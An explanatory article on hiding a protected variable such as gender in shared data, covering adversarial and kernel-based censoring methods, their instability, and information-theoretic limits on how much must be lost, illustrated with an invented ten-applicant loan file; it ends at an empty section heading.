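# Hiding a protected variable in data: how much reconstruction accuracy is lost and how the loss is reported

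## What does it mean to hide a protected variable, and what can be lost?

Organisations that hold data about people often want to share it, or build software on it, without revealing certain facts, such as a person's gender, race or age. A fact to be hidden is called the protected variable, or S. Censoring means re-encoding a dataset so that nobody can predict S from the new version, while preserving as much of everything else as possible. Most research on censoring comes from machine learning, where the main purpose is to keep automated decisions from depending on S, though some of the work is about privacy.

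The two aims conflict because S is usually correlated with other variables in the data. Gender correlates with occupation, occupation with income, and income with much of what a bank wants to know, so a method that removes gender thoroughly tends to remove some of this other information too. Papers on censoring therefore report both how well someone can still guess S and how much of the original data is preserved.

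### The vocabulary, in a loan file

Suppose a lender has the following file on ten past applicants. The people and figures are invented.

| First name | Gender | Job title | Income (thousands) | Repaid the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | woman | nurse | 34 | no |
| Maria | woman | nurse | 36 | no |
| Julia | woman | nurse | 36 | yes |
| Peter | man | nurse | 34 | no |
| Sofia | woman | electrician | 48 | yes |
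| Thomas | man | electrician | 48 | yes |
| David | man | electrician | 48 | yes |
| Martin | man | electrician | 52 | yes |
| Paul | man | electrician | 52 | yes |
| Simon | man | electrician | 52 | yes |

Each row, without the repayment column, is a record X. An *encoder* is a function that turns X into a new version Z, the *representation*, and later users receive only Z. An encoder might reduce Anna's row to the single word "nurse". A *decoder* is a function that tries to rebuild X from Z. Its best estimate of income from "nurse" is 35, the average for the four nurses, and for an electrician it would be 50. The *reconstruction error* is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt values. The estimate is off by 1 for each nurse and by 2 for each electrician, so the error on income is (4 × 1 + 6 × 4) / 10 = 2.8.

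An *adversary* is a classifier that tries to predict S from Z. Researchers use one during training, as an opponent for the encoder, or afterwards, as a test. An adversary given only job titles would guess "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every electrician, and it would be right for eight of the ten applicants. That accuracy should be compared with the *majority-class rate*, the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. Six of the ten applicants are men, so guessing "man" every time is right 60 percent of the time, and job title adds only twenty points. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (Knobbout, 2022) gives an example of a sensible requirement, that even a very competent adversary should not guess gender from a loan application with more than 60 percent accuracy. In this file, an adversary could reach that limit without using the data.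 If the file had equal numbers of women and men, the majority-class rate would be 50 percent, so the same limit would let some information through.

*Leakage* is whatever Z still reveals about S, however one measures it. Adversary accuracy is one measure and *mutual information* is another. Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z)

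Here H(S) is the uncertainty about S before seeing Z, and H(S | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty. Gender in the loan file, with four women to every six men, has 0.97 bits. Knowing the job title lowers that to 0.71, so job title reveals 0.26 bits. Zero would mean that the two variables are independent. The number of bits revealed and the adversary's accuracy need not rise together. Exact income reveals about 0.50 bits, nearly twice as much as job title, yet an adversary that uses it still gets only eight in ten right. The extra bits come from greater certainty about some people (everyone who earns 52 is a man), which accuracy does not measure.

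*Statistical parity* holds when a decision is equally frequent in every protected group, and the parity gap is the difference in frequencies. If the lender approves everyone who earns more than 40, it approves one woman in four (25 percent) and five men in six (83 percent), a gap of 58 points. If censoring makes Z independent of gender, any rule applied to Z alone will approve women and men equally often. Statistical parity is one of several definitions of fairness, and it is contested.

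### Why deleting the column fails

Deleting the gender column from the loan file does not hide gender, because an adversary can still infer it from first names and get ten out of ten right. If the lender also deletes the names, the adversary can use job title and get eight right. If the lender deletes job title as well, the adversary can still get eight right from income, because everyone below 40 is a nurse and everyone above is an electrician. The adversary drops to six, the majority-class rate, only when the lender deletes income too.

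Once job title is deleted, the lender has no data left for predicting repayment. Job title was the best predictor. Predicting that electricians repay and nurses do not is right for nine applicants in ten, while predicting that everyone repays is right for seven in ten. Because job title also reveals gender, deleting it removes both kinds of information.

Researchers call such clues redundant encodings. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe them as the reason "fairness through blindness", or ignoring an attribute such as sex or race, does not work. The best-known example is redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of color. A bank can do this using addresses alone, without a race column in its data. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) makes the same objection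 to ignoring the attribute, which it calls "fairness through unawareness".

*Bias in Bios* (2019), a study of hundreds of thousands of online biographies, measured how well classifiers could predict gender after first names and words such as "she", "his" and "mr" were deleted. The test used equal numbers of men and women from each of twenty-one occupations, so random guessing would be right half the time and occupation would not help. A simple classifier based on the words in each biography was right 65.5 percent of the time, and a neural network 68.2 percent. The most predictive remaining words included "women", "husband" and "mother". So many words correlated with gender that deleting them all was not feasible. The test probably understates how well gender can be predicted, because occupation also helps outside the balanced sample. Almost every occupation in the data had more of one gender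 than the other; among surgeons, 14.6 percent were women.

An encoder can lose less information than deletion does, but it can't avoid the loss caused by overlap between the protected variable, S, and the rest of the data. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) model each record as generated from S and everything else. If the two are statistically independent, an encoder can in principle remove S and keep everything else. Otherwise, part of everything else is evidence about S, and no encoder can both preserve all of it and hide S completely. They treat independence as an idealisation, and in their simulations small departures from it did correspondingly small damage.

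*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that shares numerical summaries of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, because that reveals past invasive treatment. But chest tubes are strongly associated with pneumothorax, and a standard method for removing information about the tube also removed some of the signal for pneumothorax.

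### The identity and the constant

Two encoders need no training at all, and they mark the ends of the range.

The identity encoder copies each record unchanged, so its reconstruction error is zero and an adversary recovers gender every time. The constant encoder replaces every record with the same symbol. No adversary can then beat the majority-class rate, and the mutual information is zero. The parity gap is also zero, because a lender who cannot tell applicants apart has to treat them alike. The decoder cannot distinguish the records either, so its best guess for everyone's income is the overall average, 44, and the error rises to 56.8, the variance of income in the file. The square root of that is about 7.5, so a typical guess misses by about 7,500.

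A constant representation is a hazard in practice. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, point out that it is a perfect solution if an encoder's only goal is to defeat the adversary, so they also require the representation to be useful for something. Knobbout warns that this requirement does not fully solve the problem. The usual training objective is a weighted sum of the two aims, and an extreme weight in either direction can still produce an uncensored copy or a constant.

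Every other method falls between these ends, but some compromises are better than others. One encoder might flip a coin for each applicant and either copy the record or blank it. The adversary is then right about everyone in the copied half and 60 percent of the blanked half, or 80 percent overall. The error on income is half of 56.8, or 28.4. A second encoder might delete only gender and first name. The adversary again scores 80 percent, and the mutual information is almost the same (0.50 bits against 0.49 for the coin), but the error on income is zero. The coin-flipping encoder discards half the incomes for almost no gain in secrecy. A loss figure is therefore hard to judge by itself, because some of the loss may be unavoidable if S is to be hidden and some may be waste.

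### Why censor the data and not the decision

To prevent unfair loan decisions, a bank could leave its data unchanged and train one classifier, constrained to approve women and men at equal rates. This is easier than censoring the data because the constraint covers a single decision, and the classifier may use gender-related facts in any way that keeps the approval rates equal. A censored representation has to block every gender-dependent decision that anyone might compute from it, so in general it has to lose more information.

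The benefit of censoring the data is that one party can do it once, and others can then build on the result without anyone having to trust them. Dwork and colleagues give an example from online advertising, in which a tracking network sorted web visitors into 66 groups and a credit-card company used the groups to choose which card to show. They call the network the data owner and the company the vendor, and they trust only the owner. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, apply the idea to lending, where a credit bureau cleans the data, a bank makes the decisions, and a government regulator oversees fair use. The bureau does not need to know who repaid earlier loans, which suits a bank that regards those records as its own. The arrangement loses some usefulness compared with letting one trusted party see everything, including S, and they call this loss the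 "cost of mistrust".

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of vendor that a data owner might distrust. An indifferent vendor wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair, while an adversarial vendor sets out to discriminate. The paper argues that protection against the adversarial vendor also covers the indifferent one, because someone who is not trying to discriminate will not do so more effectively than someone who is. This argument depends on the adversary used in training being strong. If it is weak, the owner will underestimate what a hostile vendor could do.

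The arrangement also explains why reconstruction gets attention. An owner who knew that Z would be used only to predict repayment could check how well Z predicts repayment. Often the owner does not know the later task, meaning what someone will eventually do with Z. It may be a prediction nobody has thought of yet, or sorting customers into segments, with no target to predict. Reconstruction accuracy then serves as a proxy for general usefulness. The proxy is imperfect because restoring a column nobody needs counts as much as restoring one that matters.

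Some early evidence suggests that a representation built to hide a protected variable can be reused for other tasks. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) encoded census records of 45,222 people to hide gender while keeping the representation useful for predicting income. They then used the same representation to predict age, a task it had not been built for. Compared with a predictor trained on the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7 percent, and the difference between the predictions for women and men shrank by more than 97 percent. This was one extra task on one dataset, so it shows that reuse is possible but gives little indication of how often the loss of accuracy will be small.

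### Where the idea came from

Training one network to make its output hard for another to predict dates from 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed predictability minimization. The method was meant to make the units of a code independent of one another, and it involved no protected variable. The journal version, *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992), gave each unit a predictor that estimated its value from the other units, and trained the unit to make that prediction fail. An optional extra module rebuilt the input from the code, much as a decoder does now. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019) later described the scheme as a close relative of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from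 real data.

Fairness researchers came to the problem separately. Zemel and colleagues trained an encoder, without an adversary, to assign each person probabilistically to one of a set of typical profiles, so that members of the protected group and everyone else would be assigned to each profile at the same rate. Edwards and Storkey replaced the profiles with neural networks and added an adversary to detect traces of S, crediting Schmidhuber's 1991 work for the principle. They also used the method to remove surnames printed over photographs of faces.

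The term "concept erasure" became common later, in work on language models. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) use it for removing a concept such as gender from vectors that a trained model has already produced. They contrast this with adversarial methods like Edwards and Storkey's, which change the model during training. The distinction has since become less clear: Simai and colleagues also start from a language model's finished vectors and use the term "concept erasure", but they train an encoder and a decoder to remove the concept, and they list Edwards and Storkey's paper among the forerunners.

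## How is an encoder trained to hide one variable and keep the rest?

An encoder is usually a neural network. To train it, a program encodes a batch of records and computes a loss, a single number that is lower when Z keeps more of the data and reveals less about S. The program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats these steps thousands of times. Reconstruction error readily measures how much of the data Z keeps. It is harder to measure what Z reveals about S in a way that lets the program reduce it, and training methods differ mostly in how they measure this.

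### The objective, term by term

Edwards and Storkey train four networks together: an encoder, a decoder, an adversary, and a predictor that estimates the target Y of a later task from Z. The loss is a weighted sum:

L = αC + βD + γE

C is the reconstruction error. E is the predictor's log-loss, which is low when the predictor gives a high probability to the correct value of Y. D measures the dependence between Z and S, and it comes from the adversary. If S is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and a is the probability that the adversary gives to "woman", then

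D = average of [S log a + (1 − S) log(1 − a)]

For each person, the bracket is the logarithm of the probability that the adversary gave the correct answer. D is zero when the adversary is always right and fully certain, and it becomes more negative as the adversary does worse. Lowering D therefore makes S harder to infer from Z.

An adversary using job titles in the loan file does best by giving "woman" a probability of 3/4 for nurses and 1/6 for electricians. With base-2 logarithms, D is then −0.71, the negative of the remaining uncertainty, H(S | Z). D always equals −H(S | Z) for the best possible adversary, so lowering D lowers the mutual information between S and Z by the same amount.

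Setting a weight to zero removes its term. Edwards and Storkey drop E when the representation has no later task, as when they remove text from photographs. They also allow α to be zero if nobody will reuse the representation for other predictions, but suggest keeping C in regulated fields where the data must remain interpretable. Only E involves Y, so records with a missing Y can still train the other parts. Apart from these zero settings, the theory gives no values for the weights. In their fairness experiments, they fixed α at 0.05, drew β at random from a range up to 50 and γ from a range up to 10, and tried a hundred settings per model.

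The encoder should lower D and the adversary should raise it, which makes this a min-max problem:

min over θ, max over φ, of L(θ, φ)

Here φ stands for the adversary's parameters and θ for those of the other three networks. The inner maximum is essential, because a badly trained adversary can give a low D even when the protected variable has not been hidden.

### One round of training

Taken literally, the formula requires retraining the adversary to its best after every small change to the encoder. Edwards and Storkey consider that unrealistic and alternate instead. The listing printed in their paper mixes up θ and φ, and uses α both as a weight and as the step size. With η as the step size, one full round runs as follows:

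1. Draw a random batch of records and encode them. Compute the rebuilt records and the predictions of Y and S, and from these C, D, E and L.
2. Update the adversary and hold everything else fixed: φ ← φ + η ∇φ L.
3. Draw a new batch and compute L again.
4. Update the encoder, decoder and predictor and hold the adversary fixed: θ ← θ − η ∇θ L.

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, which lists how fast L changes as each parameter changes. Step 2 has a plus sign because the adversary is trained to raise L. The adversary affects only D, so this step is ordinary classifier training. In step 4, the correction for D reaches the encoder through the adversary. The program computes which small changes to Z would lower the probability the adversary assigns to the correct answer, and then which changes to the encoder would produce those changes to Z.

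Alternation is a heuristic because there is no proof that training reaches the solution of the min-max problem, although it will stay there if it does.

### Why the training is unstable

Edwards and Storkey describe the main difficulty: an adversary that is too competent gives the encoder weak gradients, and one that is too incompetent gives it uninformative gradients. Because the loss uses a logarithm, the correction that reaches the encoder for each person is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the adversary gave to the correct answer. If the adversary has found a reliable trace of gender and p is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 and the encoder barely changes. If the adversary is badly wrong and p is 0.05, the factor is 0.95, and the encoder makes a large change in a direction set by a classifier that has not learned where the information is. Knobbout calls this signal "paradoxical".

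Changing the schedule does not solve the problem. A large adversary needs many batches to learn, so if it and the encoder take strict turns, it may never catch up with the changing encoder. Training the adversary fully before each encoder step is slow, and the gradients may then vanish. Edwards and Storkey also tried skipping updates based on the adversary's accuracy, which sometimes helped. They skipped the adversary's update when its accuracy was above a threshold such as 90 percent, and the encoder's update when the adversary's accuracy was below a threshold such as 60 percent.

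Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, attribute the problem more to weak adversaries, and suggest that extra training for the adversary might help. When they ran an earlier adversarial method, the adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted S badly, but a new one trained afterwards on the same representation predicted it easily. The two diagnoses are compatible, because the encoder should be trained to defeat the best possible adversary, but a very confident adversary gives it almost no gradient to follow. The adversary's learning speed may matter as much as its final strength, since Knobbout found that the alternating method hid S better when it trained against simple logistic regression than against a neural network.

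### A cap instead of a weight

Knobbout works without a known later task, so his starting point is the shorter loss C + βD, with a single weight. He objects to fixing that weight in advance. Nobody knows beforehand how reconstruction error and the adversary's loss relate for a given dataset, and the loan file shows how awkward this is. Three possible representations have these values, with C counting only the error on income:

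| Representation | C | D against the best adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Exact income | 0 | −0.48 |
| Job title | 2.8 | −0.71 |
| Constant | 56.8 | −0.97 |

Among these three, C + βD is lowest for exact income when β is below about 12, for job title when β is between 12 and about 210, and for the constant when β is above that. These limits are hard to guess from the columns. If the lender recorded income in single units instead of thousands, C and the limits would be a million times larger. Rescaling the columns to a common spread makes the limits independent of units, but they still vary between datasets.

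His other objections are practical. A weight of 50 guarantees nothing about how well an adversary will do, and it is hard to explain to a manager or regulator why it should be 50. Knobbout proposes to state the requirement directly:

minimize C, subject to: score of the best adversary ≤ T

The score can be accuracy, with T set to 60 percent as in his loan example. T must be at least the majority-class rate, or no encoder will qualify. Hiding the variable still conflicts with keeping the rest, but people now choose T, a quantity they can discuss.

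*Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) limits the average distortion of the data instead of disclosure, and minimizes what the adversary can learn within that limit. The training algorithm adds a penalty, ρ × max(0, distortion − limit)², and raises the weight ρ on a schedule, so the user sets only the limit. This method suits a data owner who knows how much distortion is acceptable, while Knobbout's suits one who has to meet a limit on disclosure. Each method limits only one of the two quantities, so data that meets Knobbout's limit can be nearly useless, and data that meets the distortion limit can still reveal S.

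### Dampening

To make training more stable, Knobbout measures on each batch how far the adversary is ahead of simple guessing. He calls this measure dampening:

δ = max(0, accuracy − majority rate) / (1 − majority rate)

In a batch of 60 men and 40 women, always guessing "man" results in 40 mistakes. An adversary with 80 percent accuracy makes 20, so δ = (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, which means it avoids half of those 40 mistakes. At 60 percent accuracy or less, δ is 0, and at 100 percent it is 1. If everyone in the batch has the same value of S, Knobbout sets δ to 0.

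Both sides then update on every batch, without taking turns:

θ ← θ − η(∇θ C + δ ∇θ D)

φ ← φ + η(1 − δ) ∇φ D

When the adversary is right 62 percent of the time, δ is 0.05. The encoder and decoder then train almost as if there were no adversary, while the adversary learns at 95 percent of full speed. When the adversary is right 98 percent of the time, δ is 0.95, and the adversary nearly stops learning while the encoder catches up. In effect, β becomes a weight that rises and falls with the adversary's accuracy. δ can slow the adversary before it gets too far ahead, but because δ never exceeds 1, it cannot enlarge a gradient that has already become weak.

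Because dampening is computed from accuracy, it also misses changes in certainty. Suppose one person in ten belongs to the protected group, and for some people Z raises the probability of membership from 10 to 40 percent. The best guess for everyone is still "not a member", so δ is zero and the encoder receives no correction. Knobbout tried two correlation coefficients in place of dampening and found that dampening worked best across a variety of tasks. He suspects this is because dampening grows in direct proportion to the number of extra correct guesses.

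### Stacking frozen encoders

One encoder may not remove enough of the protected variable, so Kenfack, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Stacked Auto-Encoders for Fair Representation Learning*, train several in sequence. They train the first encoder against an adversary, freeze the encoder, and feed its output to a second encoder, which has a smaller output and its own adversary. They can add more levels the same way, and at the end they keep only the chain of encoders. They reason that a single run isn't guaranteed to find the best possible adversary, but a series of adversaries may come closer to it.

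Freezing an encoder makes its losses permanent. A later encoder receives only what the earlier one passed on, so it can't restore lost information about S or anything else. Each level can therefore only keep or reduce what a decoder could recover.

In a test on census data, Kenfack and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the finished representation. Its parity gap was 21 points with two levels and 51 with an ordinary adversarial encoder. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of stacking, because the ordinary encoder had barely improved on the raw data, which gave a gap of 53 points, and the experiment involved no tuning. The experiment also gave reconstruction no weight, so it gives little evidence of how much other information the extra level removes.

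Knobbout combines stacking with dampening and the cap, T. His algorithm starts with the identity encoder, adds a new encoder with random parameters, trains it with the dampened updates for a set number of passes through the data, and freezes it. It keeps adding encoders in this way until the adversary's score is at or below T or a deadline is reached. Knobbout recommends training the adversary to completion before checking the score, because a half-trained adversary could meet the cap by accident. He argues that the algorithm must eventually succeed if each new encoder makes the adversary do worse, but that condition is an assumption about training. Even when it holds, the cap applies only to the kind of adversary used in training, and a stronger one may still exceed it.

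### Comparing the groups directly

Other methods replace the adversary with a formula for the dependence between Z and S. The encoder then has one loss to minimize, and training does not have to balance it against an adversary. Each formula gives zero for a constant representation, so the loss still needs a term for reconstruction or a later task. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* warns of a similar problem in earlier losses without an adversary, which a model could satisfy by predicting equally badly for every group.

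Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Their model already assumes that Z and S are independent, and it gives the decoder S as well as Z. Some dependence can still remain in practice, especially when S correlates with the label that the model is learning to predict. MMD penalizes it by computing a set of features of Z, averaging them within each group, and taking the squared distance between the averages:

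MMD² = ‖average of ψ(Z) for women − average of ψ(Z) for men‖²

The result depends on the features ψ. If the only feature is Z itself, the penalty compares only means. In the loan file, women earn 38.5 on average and men 47.7. If an encoder outputs only income and adds the difference of 9.2 to each woman's figure, the averages match and the penalty is zero. But the women's figures are now 43.2, 45.2, 45.2 and 57.2, while the men's are all 34, 48 or 52. Because no woman shares a value with a man, an adversary with the exact figures can identify the sex of all ten people correctly, compared with eight from the original incomes.

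Louizos and colleagues make a related criticism of Zemel and colleagues' method, which equalizes only the average rate at which each group is assigned to a profile. If the assignments are always definite for one group and uncertain for the other, the averages can match while Z still reveals the group.

A Gaussian kernel avoids this weakness. It scores the similarity of two records as exp(−c‖z − z′‖²), where c sets the kernel's width, which is equivalent to using infinitely many features. MMD is then the average similarity within one group, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between them. With unlimited data it is zero only if both groups have exactly the same distribution of Z, so in principle it can detect any difference. In practice the width matters, because a very wide kernel gives nearly the same similarity to every pair and detects little except a difference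 in means. Such a kernel would almost miss the shifted incomes.

The calculation also compares every pair of records in a batch. *Simple and Effective* (Sinigaglia, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) cites heavy computation as a drawback of matching distributions and instability as a drawback of adversaries. Louizos and colleagues reduce the computation by approximating the kernel with 500 random features. On hospital data with age as S, a linear classifier could not predict age from their penalized representation better than chance, but a random forest, which can find nonlinear patterns, could. Z therefore still depended on S despite the small penalty on training batches.

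### Measuring dependence across pairs of people

MMD compares two groups at a time, which is awkward when S is a continuous quantity such as age in years. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, can handle any kind of S. *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain* (2018) describes it as an MMD between the actual joint distribution of Z and S and the one that would hold if they were independent. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) uses the standard estimate from m records:

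HSIC = trace(KHLH) / (m − 1)²

When HSIC compares Z with S, K is a table of how similar each pair of people's representations are, and L is a table of how similar their values of S are. The matrix H subtracts averages from both tables. The trace adds up the products of matching entries, so HSIC is large when people with similar representations also tend to have similar values of S.

The choice of kernels determines what HSIC can detect, as with MMD. With kernels such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero if and only if the two variables are independent (*FairSplit*, 2026). *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) applies HSIC to a model's predictions and shows that a linear kernel on the predictions secures only "fairness in expectation", meaning that the average prediction does not vary with S. The spread of the predictions can still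 differ between groups. *FairSplit* uses a Gaussian kernel for Z and a linear one for S. The linear kernel loses nothing when S is categorical, because each category has its own column. *KINDER* (2026) also bases its method on kernel measures of independence.

HSIC is easier to estimate than mutual information, as *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) points out, and it takes the distances between representations into account. However, its size has no direct meaning. A value of 0.01 can't be converted to bits or an adversary's accuracy, and it changes with the kernel's width.

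*Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain* also uses HSIC to control what the encoder discards. The method subtracts the new version of each record from the original to get the removed part. Training then lowers the dependence between S and the new version and raises it between S and the removed part. This encourages the encoder to discard information about S rather than other information.

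### A bound on mutual information

The most direct penalty would be the mutual information I(Z; S), but nobody can compute it exactly for complicated data. An adversary gives a lower bound on it. The adversary's log-loss is at least H(S | Z), so H(S) minus that loss is at most I(Z; S). *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) derives adversarial training from this bound. Minimizing a lower bound is risky because the bound may fall while the mutual information stays the same.

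*Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) replaces the adversary with a network that estimates mutual information, and argues that this network, unlike an adversary, does not compete with the encoder and can train to convergence at every step. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, since the encoder still learns to lower a number that another network computes.

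Moyer and colleagues derive an upper bound instead. The encoder computes Z from X alone, so whatever Z reveals about S is part of what it reveals about X. From I(Z; X) they subtract I(Z; X | S), the information that Z would still give about the record to someone who already knew S. What remains is the information about S, and expanding the subtracted part gives

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − H(X | S) + H(X | Z, S)

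Job title in the loan file gives 0.97 bits of information about which of the ten records is in question. The remaining uncertainty about the record is 2.35 bits if we know the person's gender, and 1.64 bits if we know both gender and job title. The formula therefore gives 0.97 − 2.35 + 1.64 = 0.26 bits, which matches the earlier result.

For real data, H(X | S) is constant, so the training objective can omit it. H(X | Z, S) is unknown, but it cannot exceed the log-loss of a decoder that rebuilds X from Z and S. The penalty is therefore I(Z; X) plus that decoder's loss. Lowering I(Z; X) compresses Z, while lowering the decoder's loss keeps the information in Z that the decoder needs to rebuild X. Since the decoder receives S directly, Z can lose information about S without making reconstruction worse.

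This bound covers every kind of dependence, whether or not an adversary has found it. But I(Z; X) is hard to compute, so Moyer and colleagues approximate it by comparing the encoder's outputs for every pair of records in a batch. With this approximation, the bound is no longer fully guaranteed. The bound is also loose if the decoder reconstructs the data poorly. Because training drops the constant H(X | S), the penalty's value does not measure how many bits leak.

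Moyer and colleagues compared their method with Louizos and colleagues' model and a 2017 adversarial method on census data, where S was gender and always guessing the majority gender would be right 67.5 percent of the time. New neural-network adversaries predicted gender with 77.6 percent accuracy from their representation, and with 88.2 and 88.8 percent from the other two. All three methods predicted income with 83 to 84 percent accuracy. The bound thus removed more information about gender without visibly reducing accuracy on income, but an adversary still did ten points better than guessing. The size of the advantage is uncertain because Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the lower leakage originally reported for the adversarial method, and they acknowledge that they may have built a stronger adversary. On a credit dataset of only 1,000 people, the three methods performed about equally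 well.

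## How much information must be lost at the least?

Information theory gives an upper limit on how much information any encoder can keep while hiding the protected variable S completely, however it is trained. This limit helps to separate the unavoidable part of a loss from the part that a better encoder could avoid.

The limit uses mutual information for both sides of the trade-off. I(Z; S) measures leakage, as before, and I(Z; X) measures how many bits the representation Z reveals about the record X. The loss is H(X) − I(Z; X), where H(X) is the full uncertainty about the record. The loss is zero if Z identifies the record exactly and H(X) if Z is constant.

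### Deriving the bound

The bound starts from the identity behind Moyer and colleagues' penalty. To prove it, we can count what Z reveals about S and X together in either order:

I(Z; S) + I(Z; X | S) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; S | X)

The last term is zero because the encoder computes Z from X alone, perhaps with some random choices of its own, so someone who already has the record learns nothing more about S from Z. This leaves

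I(Z; X) = I(Z; S) + I(Z; X | S)

If Z is independent of S, then I(Z; S) is also zero, and

I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | S) ≤ H(X | S)

The inequality holds because Z cannot remove more uncertainty about the record than remains after we learn S. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the loss:

H(X) − I(Z; X) ≥ H(X) − H(X | S) = I(X; S)

An encoder that hides S completely must lose at least as many bits as the record reveals about S. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) derive this bound in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* and add that an encoder reaches it when H(X | Z, S) = 0, meaning that Z and S together identify the record.

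In the loan file, the ten records are all different, so H(X) is 3.32 bits. Knowing the applicant's gender lowers the uncertainty to 2.35 bits. The difference, I(X; S), is 0.97 bits, so hiding gender loses at least that much information. If the records didn't help predict gender, I(X; S) would be zero and the bound would require no loss, because an unchanged copy would already hide gender.

When S has only two values, the minimum loss, I(X; S), is at most one bit, even if each record contains hundreds of bits. This is because I(X; S) cannot exceed H(S), the entropy of S. An encoder may have to lose more than this minimum.

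### Four records in two groups

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give a small example in which an encoder does reach the bound. There are four equally likely records, two in each group. Suppose the women are a nurse and a teacher and the men are an electrician and a driver. H(X) is 2 bits, and H(X | S) is 1 bit because two records remain possible once we know the gender. At most one bit can survive. Here are two ways to replace the four records with two codes:

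| Record | Gender | Pairing across groups | Pairing within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | woman | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher | woman | 2 | 1 |
| Electrician | man | 1 | 2 |
| Driver | man | 2 | 2 |

Both encoders keep one bit of information, since each code narrows four possible records to two. Pairing records within groups leaks a full bit about gender, because code 1 always means a woman. If records are paired across groups instead, each code is equally likely to stand for a woman or a man, so the encoder leaks nothing about gender while keeping as much information as the bound allows.

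These figures are the same whether the nurse shares a code with the electrician or with the driver, because mutual information measures how far Z narrows down the record and ignores how similar the remaining candidates are. A lender who receives code 1, for example, might be dealing with a low-paid nurse or a well-paid electrician. Squared error would depend on how similar these candidates are.

### When one group is more varied than the other

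Now suppose 90 percent of the men are electricians and 10 percent are drivers, while the groups are still the same size and the women are still evenly divided between nurses and teachers. The uncertainty is 1 bit among the women and 0.47 bits among the men, so their average, H(X | S), is about 0.73 bits.

The old pairing now reveals information about gender, because half the women but 90 percent of the men get code 1. Changing the pairs doesn't help, since no set of the men's occupations covers exactly half of the men. An encoder that assigns codes without randomness can hide gender here only by giving everyone the same code, which preserves no information.

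An encoder that makes random choices can do better. Suppose it leaves the women's codes as they are and splits the men evenly between the same two codes. It can do so by giving some electricians code 2:

| Share of all men | Code 1 | Code 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Drivers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Such a table is a *coupling* of two distributions: its rows add up to one of them and its columns to the other. Other couplings have the same totals. If the encoder simply flipped a coin for every man, the cells would be 0.45 and 0.45 for electricians and 0.05 and 0.05 for drivers, and the code would reveal nothing about a man's occupation. In general, the code reveals

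H(occupation) + H(code) − H(table)

bits about it, where H(table) is the entropy of the cells. The totals determine the first two terms, so the most informative table is the one with the lowest entropy. It is called the *minimum-entropy coupling*. The table above has an entropy of 1.36 bits, so a man's code reveals 0.47 + 1 − 1.36 = 0.11 bits about his occupation. A woman's code reveals a full bit about hers. The average is about 0.55 bits, well below the limit of 0.73.

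Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use this construction for unequal groups, and state that no encoder can reach the limit in such cases. That is too pessimistic. As Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026) explain in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations*, an encoder that can make random choices always reaches H(X | S) if the record determines S. In this example it needs a third code:

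| Record | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Electrician | 56% | 44% | 0 |
| Driver | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With exact fractions of 5/9 and 4/9 for electricians, women and men both receive the three codes 50, 40 and 10 percent of the time, so the code is independent of gender. Anyone who knows the gender can read the occupation from the code, so the encoder keeps all 0.73 bits. The two-code version lost 0.18 bits because it used too few codes.

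Coban and colleagues' proof gives a method that works for any two groups with no records in common. The encoder takes each real record, draws a random record from the other group, and releases both without indicating which is real. Anna's entry might become "Anna or Thomas". Every pair consists of one random woman and one random man, so the pair reveals nothing about the real applicant's gender. In the loan file, this method keeps 2.35 bits, which is exactly the limit.

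A lender would have little use for the result, because a pair such as Anna and Thomas does not show whether the applicant is a nurse or an electrician. Deleting only gender and first name preserves every job title and income exactly, yet keeps just 1.97 bits. The random pairs keep more bits mainly because they preserve information about which individual applied, which mutual information weights the same as any other information.

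### When both groups contain the same records

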